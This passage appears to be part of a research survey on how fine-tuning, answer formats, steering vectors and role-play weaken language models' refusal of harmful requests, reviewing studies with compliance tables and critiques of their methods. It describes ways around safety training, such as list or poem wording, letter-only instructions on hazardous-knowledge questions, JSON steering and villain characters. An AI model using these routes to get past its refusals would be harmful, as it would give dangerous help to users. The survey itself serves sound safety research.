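They gathered requests from seven public test sets and had GPT-4o cut each one down to its harmful core, using only words from the original. They dropped the 4% of requests that had nothing to cut, which left 2,134 pairs. They sent both versions to 36 chat models from seven families and had GPT-4o judge the responses. Harmful compliance was higher with the style wording in 32 of the 36 models. The increase was largest in the Mistral models and smallest in the Gemma and Llama models, a few of which became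 less compliant.

Xiao and colleagues argue that this inflates the published rates because the style wording has nothing to do with the harm. Their argument is only partly convincing. Cutting a request down often leaves a bare phrase, and a model has less reason to give instructions when nobody has asked for any. The cuts also removed more than style, including a detail about the means available in one request and the verb that said what to produce in others. Some of the difference may therefore come from comparing full requests with fragments.

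Xiao and colleagues avoided this problem in a smaller test by adding wording instead of removing it. They wrote each of 50 core harmful requests in six styles. Asking for a list raised harmful compliance by an average of only 1.5 percentage points across the 36 models, compared with 10.2 points for a poem, 13.4 for a news story and 28.7 for Shakespearean English. List wording alone therefore has very little effect on an ordinary chat model, and the large effects in the 2024 experiments came from training.

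To see what distinguished the more susceptible models, Xiao and colleagues measured attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token. For 35 of the models, they subtracted the average attention to the harmful core from the average attention to the style words. Models with a larger difference tended to show a larger rise in compliance, with a rank correlation of 0.456 (1 would mean identical orderings). The correlation disappeared on two of the seven test sets, one with requests so blatant that models refused nearly all of them and one with ambiguous medical requests.

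Models from one family share much of their training, so the 35 models are not independent cases. Mistral models were highest on both measures, so a few families could account for much of the correlation. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that attention weights are a disputed guide to what a model relies on, and they did not alter the attention to see whether refusal changed. They found no significant correlation with model size or release date. Longer style wording had a slightly larger effect (r = 0.129).

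### Training on a single style

Xiao and colleagues then trained models on particular styles. They took 1,000 Alpaca instructions that had nothing to do with lists or poems and removed any style wording. From these they made versions that asked for a list or a poem, with the style wording at the beginning or the end. GPT-4o wrote new answers for every version. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on each version, and on the original and style-free ones, then tested each resulting model on the 2,134 harmful requests in all of these styles.

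Training on every version made the model more compliant with harmful requests. The original instructions, which mixed styles, increased compliance the least overall, and lists increased it the most, including on requests in other styles. Compliance rose most sharply when the test requests matched the training style. For example, a model trained on poems became especially likely to comply with harmful requests for poems. Mixing in style-free examples reduced the increase, while the position of the style wording within the instruction made little difference.

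Since the topics and the number of examples were the same throughout, these differences must come from the style of the requests and answers.

The model evidently learned something about being asked for a list, and did not just learn to comply after the phrase that opened its training requests. When Xiao and colleagues asked for lists in different words, harmful compliance still rose significantly. It rose considerably less when the harmful requests shared only some opening wording with the training data and did not ask for a list.

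A larger experiment used 10,000 examples in each of six styles, with and without added safety examples. The table gives the change in harmful compliance for Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points, on requests in the same style as the training:

| Style | No safety examples | Ordinary safety examples | Safety examples in the same style |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | +28.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 |
| Poem | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
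| News story | +34.2 | +4.5 | −8.2 |
| Legal document | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 |
| Shakespearean English | +13.2 | −6.9 | −34.0 |
| Code function | +36.0 | −1.7 | −8.4 |

Fifty safety examples in the matching style were enough to restore refusal to its original level or above, including in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma. The models also kept most of their gains in answering harmless requests in the trained style, so they had not started refusing everything, but Xiao and colleagues did not test for over-refusal.

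Safety examples matched to the style of the training data closed a safety gap that ordinary ones left for poems, news stories and legal documents. For lists, the two kinds worked about equally well in Llama. If training on lists had taught the model to make an exception for list requests, ordinary examples should have done less than matched ones to remove it.

The damage to refusal also varies in how far it spreads beyond the trained style. After training on news stories, Llama's compliance rose by 34.2 points on harmful requests for news stories, but by only 0.8 points on the harmful requests in their original wording. After training on legal documents, compliance rose by 52.3 points on the original wording, almost as much as on requests for legal documents. Llama seems to have lost refusal generally after the legal training, but mainly for requests in the trained style after the news training.

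### Lists as a sign of a harmless request

Xiao and colleagues suggest that a model is trained on so many harmless requests for lists that it comes to treat the format itself as a sign of harmlessness. The matching effect fits this idea, and so does a finding about OLMo, whose developers publish their instruction data. Style phrases that made OLMo models comply with harmful requests were more common in that data than phrases that did not.

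Learning that a style is harmless can't explain the result of the 2024 rewriting test, however, because the test didn't change the instructions and so added no requests for lists that could have taught the model such requests are safe. It also doesn't explain why training on lists made Llama-3.1-8B more compliant with harmful requests for poems. At most, it adds to some broader effect.

### Displaced refusals

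Another explanation, suggested by Li and colleagues, is that models usually refuse briefly and training on long, itemized answers disrupts this habit. The part about length is weak, because *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) reports that over 90% of the harmless examples that most damaged safety had exceptionally short answers.

Part of this conflict may come from the rankings. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* that gradient measures tend to give short answers higher scores unless researchers correct for the size of the gradient, although short answers do not always do more damage. He and colleagues had found the same bias and corrected for it. But the bias can't fully explain the conflict, because the 2025 work also trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on examples of different lengths and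 found that short ones weakened refusal. In the DataShield experiments, by contrast, the low-risk examples had shorter answers, so length evidently does not predict damage consistently.

Neither a long list nor a one-word answer begins like a refusal. He and colleagues raised the possibility that training on lists might shift the first words of a reply from an apology to the first item.

Refusals would be especially vulnerable to such a shift because so many of them begin the same way. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) collected replies to 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests. Half of Llama-3-8B's replies to the harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information", while the most common opening among replies to the harmless ones accounted for about 1%. In a separate experiment, they found that a model learned to give one fixed refusal about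 as quickly as it learned to give a fixed, unrelated sentence. They conclude that stock refusals are a narrow habit that is easy to acquire and overwrite.

They also tested whether varied refusals that discuss the particular request last longer. After safety training with stock refusals, further harmless training raised Mistral-7B's rate of harmful replies from 23.9% to 86.5%. With varied refusals, the rate rose from 10.5% to 70.1%. The model trained on varied refusals ended up safer, but it had also started safer, and the two rates rose by nearly the same amount (62.6 and 59.6 points). In Qwen2.5-7B, the rate rose slightly more with varied refusals. Only the third pairing of model and data showed a clearly smaller rise with varied refusals. Stock wording may make refusal harder to teach well, but these results only modestly support the claim that it makes refusal easier to lose.

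The better evidence comes from a defense that Xiao and colleagues included for comparison. It limits how much fine-tuning can change the first few tokens of a reply and constrains the rest less. With this limit, 10,000 list examples raised Llama's harmful compliance on list requests by 0.5 points instead of 28.0, and 10,000 poems raised it by 0.6 points instead of 39.4. None of the six styles raised it by more than 0.6 points. The training contained no safety examples, so protecting the opening words was apparently enough to prevent nearly all of the increase.

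The limited models learned less of the style, making about a third of the usual gain for lists and nearly three quarters for poems, so for lists the limit may have worked partly by weakening the training overall. The limit also failed in one case, as Gemma's compliance with harmful requests in Shakespearean English rose by 26.7 points with the limit and by 16.0 without it. Still, the poem result is hard to explain unless much of the damage occurs at the start of the reply.

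### Damage from any training

Lists may also stand out partly because of how researchers searched for harmful examples, if nearly any fine-tuning weakens refusal and lists do so only a little more. *When Safety Routing Breaks* tested this by selecting the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful examples. These should have been safe if the damage came only from examples that push the weights in a harmful direction. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 6.2% of harmful requests before training, 52.7% after full-parameter training on the selected examples, and 76.2% after training on 100 random ones. Using the selected examples instead of random ones therefore prevented only about a third of the increase.

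With a second ranking, taken from the work on short answers, the low-conflict examples gave 66.7%. In the version of Llama with 10,000 extra refusals, low-conflict examples did more damage than random ones (70.6% compared with 63.4%). The researchers conclude that conflict with safety training affects how severe the damage is but is not needed to cause it.

The ranking behind the 52.7% used only resemblance to harmful examples, so it may not have picked out safe ones. He and colleagues had already found that such a ranking sorts Alpaca badly: the lowest-ranked 100 examples led to 53.1% harmful compliance and the highest-ranked to 46.6%. When they also took account of how the model refuses, the lowest-ranked examples led to only 3.8%, less than random ones. Li and colleagues measured 0% after training on their 1,000 lowest-ranked examples. These two results show that a model can learn from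 harmless data and go on refusing. The 52.7% is therefore good evidence that some examples do damage without looking suspicious, but not that all examples do damage.

The gradients lead to a similar conclusion. He et al. compared the average gradient of each kind of example with that of harmful examples. The cosine similarity was 0.05 for lists and about −0.04 for random examples, with very little variation between random samples. Training on lists therefore pushes the weights slightly toward harmful answers, while training on random examples pushes them slightly away. But random examples also weakened refusal, so something other than this push must contribute.

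Wang and colleagues tracked such a change during training. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples and measured how far its weights moved along a "danger" direction, which they found by training the model on harmful answers. The weights moved quickly at first, while a safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. Then the movement slowed and the score fell below 1. This suggests that a model's weights can change by some amount before refusal breaks down, which would explain why results differ so much with the amount of training. However, finding the danger direction and fine-tuning on Dolly both involved training a model to imitate answers, so some of the shared movement may reflect only practice in answering.

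When the topics and the number of examples are the same, general drift could explain part of the difference between styles only if some styles change the weights more than others. For example, a model that rarely writes lists unprompted would have to change more to learn answers rewritten as lists than to learn the originals. Neither He and colleagues nor Xiao and colleagues compared how much each training set changed the weights, so their studies lack the comparison with an unrelated change of equal size that the definition of entanglement requires. They also didn't look for a direction for list-writing inside the model and test whether removing it alters refusal.

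## Multiple-choice and JSON answers

A model asked for a list can still open with a refusal and leave the list out. But when the reply has to be a single letter, or a JSON object that another program will read, the model can refuse only by breaking the format.

Software can also enforce a format. According to *ExtractBench* (2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each offer a mode that turns the developer's JSON template into a grammar and blocks any token that would violate it. The model can then refuse in ordinary sentences only if the template includes a field that could hold them. Nothing blocked refusals in the experiments below, so any drop in refusal came from the models themselves.

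### Hazardous questions with and without options

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* compares multiple-choice and open-ended versions of WMDP, a public test of 3,668 four-option questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The researchers made the open-ended version by removing the options and rewording the 830 questions that depended on them. They gave both versions to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. For the open-ended version, they sampled ten replies per question from Llama and eight from Qwen and searched them for stock refusal phrases. For multiple choice, they looked only at the most likely first token and counted anything other than A, B, C or D as a refusal.

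Llama refused in 10.1% of its open-ended replies and Qwen in 1.3%. In multiple choice, both models almost never refused, even on questions that Llama usually refused when they were open-ended. This difference concerns a minority of the questions. Much of the later analysis uses 154 questions that Llama refused in at least six of ten attempts and answered correctly in multiple choice. The matching group for Qwen has only 40 questions, even though it required only one refusal per question.

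Both models picked the right letter about as often for questions they refused as for questions they never refused. A multiple-choice score is therefore a poor predictor of whether a model would refuse the same question in conversation. The similar accuracy also shows that the models have some information about the topics they refuse to discuss, though recognizing an answer among four is easier than producing it.

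### How the letter and the refusal develop

Earlier research traced how models answer multiple-choice questions. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) found that one to three middle layers select the letter, and that a few attention heads then raise its score. An attention head is a part of a layer that copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) describes work from 2023 which found that, at the end of the prompt, some of these heads attend to the label of the correct option.

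The WMDP researchers compared this process with refusal using the tuned lens, which works like the logit lens but first passes each layer's activation through a mapping trained to predict the model's final output. In Llama, which has 32 layers, the probability of the correct letter jumps between layers 15 and 18, whether or not the model refuses the open-ended version of the question. They tracked refusal by the probability of the token "I", which begins 99.5% of Llama's refusals but only 1.7% of its other replies. On open-ended questions that Llama tends to refuse, this probability climbs more gradually, from about layer 11 to about layer 25. In Qwen, the letter appears at layers 22 to 25, while refusal builds from layer 16 to layer 35. In multiple choice, the probability of "I" stays near zero throughout.

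The researchers conclude that a fast process for choosing a letter preempts a slower one that would have led to a refusal. The timing fits this only loosely, because in both models refusal starts to build before the letter appears. The flat refusal line is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers trained a separate lens for each format. They trained the multiple-choice lens on prompts that almost always lead to a letter, so it could easily miss a faint refusal signal in the middle layers.

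Measurements along the refusal direction don't depend on the lens. At layer 11 of Llama, the questions it usually refused had a cosine with the refusal direction of 0.11 to 0.12 in open-ended form and about 0.035 in multiple-choice form. Harmless requests had a cosine of about 0.03, and plainly harmful ones about 0.34. By this measure, Llama represents a hazardous multiple-choice question almost as it does a harmless request. In Qwen, the cosines were close to zero in both formats, and the researchers treat that result as suggestive at most.

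Competition from the chosen letter can't have lowered the cosine at layer 11, because the letter's jump comes later, at layer 15, and a later layer can't affect an earlier one at the same token. The cause must lie in how the model processes the prompt, perhaps in the options, the instructions or the general look of an exam. Some of the difference may be unrelated to harm, since the study gives a single reference value for harmless requests rather than one for each format.

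### The instruction to give only a letter

A multiple-choice test usually adds options to a question and tells the model to reply with only a letter. The researchers tested the options with and without that instruction. On the 154 Llama questions, the refusal token still had a probability of about 0.5 when the prompt contained the options but not the instruction. Adding the instruction cut this to about 0.05 and raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75. Merely describing the task as multiple choice left the refusal token's probability between 0.34 and 0.52. Rewording or moving the instruction made little difference, and Qwen showed the same pattern on its 40 questions.

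Most of the effect thus comes from an instruction about the form of the reply, which the model follows instead of refusing. It is harder to say whether strict formats differ from other instructions in this respect. An equally strict instruction that leaves room for a refusal, such as a one-sentence limit, would be a useful control. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Choices Become Risks* that an explicit option to refuse restored refusal in most of the models given one, but hardly in Llama-3.1-8B. In that model, a small pilot of training on matched harmful and harmless questions removed the gap.

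### Removing the heads that select the letter

If choosing a letter suppresses refusal, disabling the parts of the model that choose it should bring refusal back. The WMDP study ranked Llama's attention heads by how much each one added to the scores of the four answer letters, and ablated the top ten, which lie in roughly the last quarter of the network. On questions that Llama usually refused in open-ended form, the probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of the refusal token rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Ablating ten random heads from the same layers changed almost nothing.

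The effect is real but small. The correct letter was still far more likely than a refusal, so Llama would normally still have answered. The refusal token's probability also stayed far below the roughly 0.5 it reached when the prompt had options but no letter-only instruction. The researchers had checked that "I" signals refusal in open-ended replies, but a damaged model answering an exam question might use it to begin something else.

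The rise may not even require a hidden refusal signal. A model converts raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so lowering the scores of the letters increases the share of every other token. Suppose the four letters hold 99% of the probability, the refusal token 0.75% and all other tokens 0.25%. If ablation divides the weight of the letters by 8 and leaves everything else alone, the refusal token's new share is

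0.75 / (99/8 + 0.75 + 0.25) ≈ 5.6%

These numbers are illustrative, but they roughly reproduce the observed rise without any change in the refusal token's score. Ablating random heads can't rule out this explanation, because it barely lowers the letters' scores. A better test would be to compare the refusal token's raw score before and after ablation. If it stayed the same, refusal would have become more likely only because the letters' scores fell, whereas a rise would mean the heads had been suppressing refusal.

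The result also did not hold in two other cases. In Qwen, the ablation left the letter mostly intact and the refusal token near zero. The researchers report the same outcome under a system prompt that demanded a letter. This fits poorly with their explanation, because such an instruction is what suppresses refusal. The evidence that answer selection competes with refusal is therefore a small change in one 8-billion-parameter model, under only some prompts.

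### Steering toward valid JSON

In February 2026, another group of researchers changed the format by steering the model's activations. They steered three fairly old models, Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B and Gemma 7B, along two vectors computed from harmless requests alone. The first vector represents how a model's activations change when a request asks for JSON. The second represents the difference between agreeing to a request and declining it.

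Both vectors did their intended job. JSON steering increased the share of replies that a program could read as valid JSON. Compliance steering made all three models refuse fewer harmless requests, and GPT-4 rated the steered models' answers to ordinary questions more highly. The researchers then sent 400 harmful requests from HarmBench directly, with no attempt to disguise them:

| Model | Harmful compliance: no steering | JSON steering | Compliance steering |
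|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0% | 11.5% | 16.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.0% | 20.0% | 38.5% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.25% | 15.5% | 25.5% |

The compliance result is not very surprising, since a vector that points away from refusing harmless requests could well point away from refusing harmful ones too. JSON steering is more interesting because its data included no refusals.

The effect appeared smaller on SorryBench, a second set of harmful requests. JSON steering lowered refusal rates by 3 to 5 percentage points according to one automated judge and by 2 to 15 points according to another. The two judges also gave very different refusal rates for Llama-3-8B without steering, 86% and 25%. Refusal fell in every comparison, so the direction of the effect seems fairly certain, though its size is still unclear.

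The researchers attribute the damage mainly to the first few tokens of the reply. A JSON object opens with a brace and a refusal with an apology or a similar phrase, so steering toward one makes the other less likely. The rest of the reply then has to fit that opening. To test this, they measured how much steering changed the model's predictions at each position in a set of harmful replies. The change was greatest at the first few tokens and then leveled off. This fits their explanation, but changing the format would probably affect the start of a reply most even if it had no effect on refusal. A more direct test would be to steer only after the first few tokens.

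They also looked at whether steering made Llama-3-8B's activations for harmful requests resemble those for harmless ones. In a two-dimensional projection of the activations at one late layer, 58.2% of harmful requests crossed to the harmless side under JSON steering and 60.8% under compliance steering. Despite these similar shares, compliance steering produced almost twice as much harmful compliance, so crossing to the harmless side is a poor predictor of whether the model complies.

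There is a simpler reason for caution too. Adding a vector αv to an activation h changes its reading along any direction w by the same amount, whatever the request:

w·(h + αv) − w·h = α(w·v)

Where the vector is added, it shifts harmless and harmful requests equally, so the two groups can remain as distinct as before. The model may therefore still be able to tell them apart, even if the shift moves requests across a fixed boundary.

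In Llama-3-8B, a new compliance vector avoided most of the original vector's increase in compliance with harmful requests, while keeping about half of its reduction in refusals of harmless ones. The researchers computed the new vector from examples that paired harmless requests with agreement and harmful requests with refusal. In a separate comparison, the model complied with 5% of harmful requests with the new vector, 36% with the original and 4% with no steering. It refused 1% of harmless requests with the new vector, 0% with the original and 2% with no steering. Much of the damage from compliance steering therefore came from how the original vector was built. The researchers did not report an equivalent test for JSON.

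### Whether a random vector would do the same

The JSON experiment has no control with a random vector of the same length, which matters because steering in any direction can disturb refusal. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Rogue Scalpel* that random vectors raised harmful compliance from 0% to between 1% and 13% (4.6% on average in Llama-3.1-8B), and that harmful feature vectors had almost no overlap with the refusal direction. JSON steering raised harmful compliance by 11.5 to 18 points. That is more than the average for random vectors, but the models, steering strengths and judges were different, so it isn't clear how much of the increase is due to JSON.

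Measuring the overlap between the JSON vector and the refusal direction would help but probably wouldn't settle the matter. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) measured this overlap for vectors that represent traits such as sycophancy and openness. On direct harmful requests, steering typically changed harmful compliance by less than 15 points in either direction. In tests that added a simple attack, a vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in its effect in all but the smallest of the six models, which has 3 billion parameters.

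When Li and colleagues removed the overlapping part from each vector, the average effect shrank by only about 15% to 25% in the larger models, even though such a close relationship suggests that the overlap is what weakens refusal. They suggest that refusal involves more than one direction, or that later layers rebuild the removed part. Either way, a JSON vector at right angles to the refusal direction could still weaken refusal.

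Steering toward JSON weakened refusal in all three older models, but without a random-vector control, the result doesn't establish entanglement. A comparison with a vector for another format that is equally effective at changing the reply would be even more informative.

### Reading multiple-choice safety scores

The WMDP results matter for safety testing even if the proposed mechanism is wrong. A high score shows that a model can pick out hazardous facts, but not that it would state them when asked, because the multiple-choice format removes most refusals. A low score isn't evidence of good refusal either, since a model that knows little chemistry will do badly with or without safety training.

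Format also affects scores on tests of other safety properties. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave five large models from early 2026 the same items in multiple-choice and open-ended form. Measured safety was higher in the open-ended form, by 4.8 points on a test of social bias, 5.7 on truthfulness and 19.6 on sycophancy. On MMLU's exam questions, which test knowledge, scores were instead 9.2 points higher in the multiple-choice form.

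The answer format could also change which model looked better. On the sycophancy items, GPT-5.2 gave independent answers more often than Claude Opus 4.6 in multiple choice (57.1% compared with 42.1%) but less often in open-ended form (60.0% compared with 75.0%).

These gaps may partly reflect how the answers were scored. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers, while another model judged the open-ended ones, and Gringras attributes the difference to the whole measuring procedure. None of the items tested hazardous knowledge. The WMDP comparison has a similar scoring problem, since it scores one format by a single token and the other by searching for phrases.

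The WMDP researchers recommend reporting open-ended results alongside multiple-choice ones. For the two models they tested, that would separate how much hazardous material the model knows from how often it declines to share it, which a single accuracy figure combines. The refusal rate on these questions would be sobering, because Llama declined only about one time in ten even without the letter-only instruction.

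## Playing characters and writing fiction

Unlike a model restricted to single-letter answers, a model playing a character or writing fiction can still refuse. It can turn down a harmful request as a pirate would, or write a story about a bomber without explaining how to make the bomb. If playing characters still weakens refusal, the cause must be something other than a format that prevents it.

### Ninety-five characters

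Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct 95 times, each time on one character from RoleBench, a public collection of character profiles, questions and answers. (This is not the Zhao whose group separated harmfulness from refusal.) On average, the role-play score rose from 19.6 to 27.3, while the refusal rate on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, fell from 98.5% to 74.8%.

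The role-play score measures how closely the wording of a reply matches a reference answer, averaged over general questions and questions about the character's life and knowledge. RoleBench also has a measure of speaking style, which the researchers considered unnecessary for models that each play one character. A higher score therefore mainly shows that a model learned the expected answers, not that it plays its character well.

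They then trained three models on ten of the characters and averaged refusal over AdvBench, HEx-PHI and part of a third set, BeaverTails:

| Model | Refusal before | After full-parameter training | After LoRA training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.1% | 73.0% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.3% | 81.3% | 83.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.1% | 91.4% | 85.7% |

Full-parameter training reduced refusal by 22.1 points in Llama, 13.0 in Qwen and 6.7 in Gemma. Role-play improved by 5.1 points in Llama, 7.6 in Qwen and 8.7 in Gemma, so the models that improved more at role-play lost less refusal. LoRA improved Llama's role-play slightly more than full-parameter training did, while reducing refusal about half as much. These results are evidence against the idea that learning to play a character directly displaces refusal.

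The averages combine characters with very different refusal rates. The model refused 23.5% of harmful requests when playing Freddy Krueger, the murderer in the *A Nightmare on Elm Street* films. It refused 44.7% as Gaston, the vain hunter in Disney's *Beauty and the Beast*, 88.9% as Stephen Hawking, and 94.0% as a wise ruler called Queen Catherine. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the more villainous the character, the greater the loss. They labeled the characters positive, negative or complex themselves, and acknowledge that some labels may be wrong. With only ten characters, the contrast between the extremes is more convincing than any finer ranking.

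The low refusal rates for villains may also exaggerate the danger. GPT-4o judged whether each reply explicitly rejected the request, so a reply that stayed in character and gave no useful help still counted as a failure to refuse. In one published example, a model playing Gaston answered a question about poisoning a relative by boasting about his own drinking. The reply was callous but contained no instructions. The original Llama had answered the same question with a warning and medical advice, which isn't an explicit refusal either. Freddy's 23.5% refusal rate therefore doesn't mean that the model gave harmful help in the other 76.5% of cases.

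### Staying close to the original model

Zhao and colleagues also developed a training method to limit the damage. It starts by looking for risky examples in the role-play data. The original model reads each question x under two descriptions, one of the character alone and one that adds unsafe guidelines, and the method compares how likely the training answer y is under each:

role score = log [p_role(y | x) / p_original(y | x)]

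unsafe score = log [p_unsafe(y | x) / p_original(y | x)]

An example counts as risky if its unsafe score is higher than its role score. Since p_original appears in both scores, it cancels out, and an example is risky if p_unsafe is greater than p_role. This means the answer suits an unscrupulous version of the character better than the character as described. This test picked out about 40% of the examples for Freddy and Gaston but only 20% for Hawking.

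The model then trains on all the examples, with an extra penalty on the risky ones:

loss = imitation loss + λ × KL(new model, original model)

The KL divergence is zero when the two models give every possible answer the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities differ more. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The new model still learns from risky examples, but it is penalized for moving far from what the original would have written.

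With this method, Llama's average refusal after full-parameter training was 87.1% instead of 73.0%, and its role-play score was 26.9 instead of 26.6. Qwen and Gemma kept nearly all of their role-play gains, with refusal at 92.0% and 95.2% respectively. The researchers set λ separately for each character. For four of Llama's ten characters they set it to zero, which is the same as ordinary fine-tuning.

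Much of the original damage to refusal looks like general drift, which makes a conflict with a particular set of in-character answers less likely. Llama's refusal rate was 82.9% when the penalty was applied to the same number of randomly chosen examples, and 82.3% when it was applied only to examples the method had rated as safe. So about 70% of the improvement came from keeping the model close to its old behavior on any examples. Choosing the risky ones added 4.2 points to the refusal rate and preserved more of the role-play.

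### What a control without characters would show

The study has no control run trained on an equal amount of ordinary questions and answers. In the DataShield experiments, training on ordinary instructions caused modest to severe damage to refusal in this same Llama model, depending on the dataset, but the small Alpaca run in *Safety Offset Learning* hardly changed its model's harmfulness score. Ordinary training could therefore account for all of Llama's 22-point loss or almost none of it.

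The training may also have weakened other skills. Refusal under attack fell steeply in Llama but rose slightly in Qwen and Gemma. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the models had become worse at reading encoded requests.

The comparison between characters is more useful, because the original model, the data source and the training procedure were the same. General drift can't easily explain a 70-point gap between Freddy Krueger and Queen Catherine, unless one had far more training data than the other. Queen Catherine's refusal rate was close to the original model's average, so the amount of refusal behavior a model loses apparently depends on which character it learns, and can be very small.

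But a murderer's lines may not be harmless training data. The researchers read through Gaston's examples and found the risky ones more abrasive and exaggerated than the rest. Training on hostile answers could weaken refusal even without role-play. Another possibility is that Llama was reluctant to write some of a villain's lines. *Safety Offset Learning* found that harmless answers did more damage when the model had been more inclined to refuse the requests. To separate these explanations, researchers could rewrite each villain's answers in a neutral voice, keeping the content, and train on both versions.

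Role-play training can strengthen refusal if the data teach the model to refuse. *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model whose safety score on adversarial dialogues rose from 42.5 to 73.5 after role-play training, although its general abilities as an agent declined significantly. The report credits the role-play data with teaching the model to refuse in high-risk dialogues. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) trains a safety-minded role into the model as a defense against attacks.

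### Role descriptions in ordinary data

Many ordinary datasets contain a little role-play too, such as a line telling the model to answer as a doctor. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, tested what such a line does by training on the same questions and answers with and without it. They used LoRA and two datasets, one of medical questions with the model cast as a medical professional, and one of questions about Singapore with the model cast as a tour guide. In some versions they also had another model reformat the answers. The table gives the share of unsafe replies to 5,000 undisguised harmful questions, first without the role description and then with it:

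| Training data | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 4.4% | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Medical | 13.9% → 15.3% | 40.3% → 41.2% | 13.4% → 11.1% |
| Medical, reformatted | 3.0% → 4.5% | 39.9% → 37.7% | 5.9% → 6.3% |
| Singapore | 4.1% → 5.4% | 21.7% → 25.7% | 4.4% → 5.1% |
| Singapore, reformatted | 3.1% → 4.5% | 24.0% → 26.0% | 4.3% → 4.3% |
| Singapore, reformatted, mentions of being an AI removed | 39.3% → 64.2% | 38.0% → 32.8% | 5.8% → 6.4% |

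The role description made Llama less safe in all five comparisons, by about 1.4 points in four of them and by 24.9 in the fifth. The effect was larger when attacks disguised the harmful questions. For example, after training on the original medical data, Llama gave unsafe replies to 77.3% of disguised questions without the role description and 95.8% with it. The role description had no consistent effect on Mistral or Qwen2. Li and colleagues say that role-play usually harms safety, but their results support this only for Llama.

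These comparisons are closer to a proper control than the 95 characters are, because the questions and answers are the same in each pair. But besides assigning a role, the added line included the instruction to "answer the question truthfully", which might itself encourage compliance, and it moved the question to a different place in the prompt. A version with that instruction but no role would show how much the role contributes.

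The role description did not change Llama's training loss, so it evidently didn't make the answers harder to learn. Li and colleagues suspect that it disturbs the assistant identity Llama acquired in earlier training, but they call the mechanism "still mysterious".

Rewriting the medical answers as Markdown lists made all three models safer, although lists were among the most damaging examples in other studies. The researchers think the models had already seen so many answers in this format that learning it required little change.

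### Directions for role-play and hypothetical stories

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, trained a model to refuse and then looked inside it for traces of role-play.

They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra safety training on 1,300 harmful and 1,300 harmless prompts. At every layer, they recorded the activation x at the start of the reply, before and after training, and fitted the linear rule that best predicted the new activation from the old one:

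new activation ≈ Wx + b

If training had changed nothing, W would be the identity matrix I, which leaves every vector as it is. So W − I describes how the change depends on the activation. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits this matrix into separate parts:

(W − I)x = σ₁(v₁·x)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·x)u₂ + …

Each part measures the activation's component along one direction, v, multiplies it by a strength, σ, and adds a push of that size along another direction, u. The parts are ordered from strongest to weakest, and the v directions are at right angles to one another. If σ₁ is 5 and σ₂ is 1, an activation with components of 2 along v₁ and 3 along v₂ gets a push of 10 from the first part and 3 from the second.

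Pan and colleagues call v₁ the dominant direction. In the later layers, it predicted whether the model would refuse about as well as a refusal direction computed in the usual way. Removing v₁ at layer 25 eliminated the model's refusals.

To interpret the smaller directions, they traced each reading back through the network and divided it among the words of the prompt. At layer 14, the dominant direction responded mostly to the harmful subject. The second responded to words such as "imagine", "fictional" and "hypothetical", and the fifth to the name ChatGPT, which is common in role-play attacks. They also estimated how much each of these directions contributed to the dominant direction at layer 25: 0.517 for the dominant direction at layer 14, −0.108 for the second and 0.094 for the fifth. Hypothetical wording therefore worked slightly against refusal, and mentioning ChatGPT worked slightly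 in favor of it.

The apparent link between refusal and role-play can be explained more simply by the training data than by shared machinery. Pan and colleagues made many of the harmful prompts by running harmful requests through known attack methods, several of which wrap a request in a role or an imaginary scene. The harmless prompts were requests in their original form. Fictional framing therefore predicted harm in this dataset, and a model could learn to detect it even if its ability to write fiction had no link to refusal. If the attacks had all mentioned cooking, the same analysis might have found a cooking direction. Pan and colleagues warn that safety training may pick up spurious correlations of this kind.

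The method is also poorly suited to finding role-play ability. They point out that it can miss features the model already had, because it records only what safety training changed. Llama could play characters before this training began.

The labels on the directions are tentative too. They are based on a table of words from one handmade prompt, which combines a fictional study, a made-up version of ChatGPT and a demand for a cheerful opening. The supposed role-play direction responded to fragments of the name ChatGPT, so it may detect only the name. Even the dominant direction may represent the judgment of whether a prompt is safe more than the act of declining, because in one of the two training methods the model learned to label prompts as safe or unsafe instead of writing refusals.

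The researchers tested one of the smaller directions, the sixth, which responded to imagined scenes combined with a promise to help. When they removed it, the model stopped refusing one family of attack prompts but still refused others. This is good evidence that small directions can affect refusal, although the researchers did not compare the result with removing a random direction. They did not test the hypothetical and ChatGPT directions individually.

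### Refusing harmless role-play

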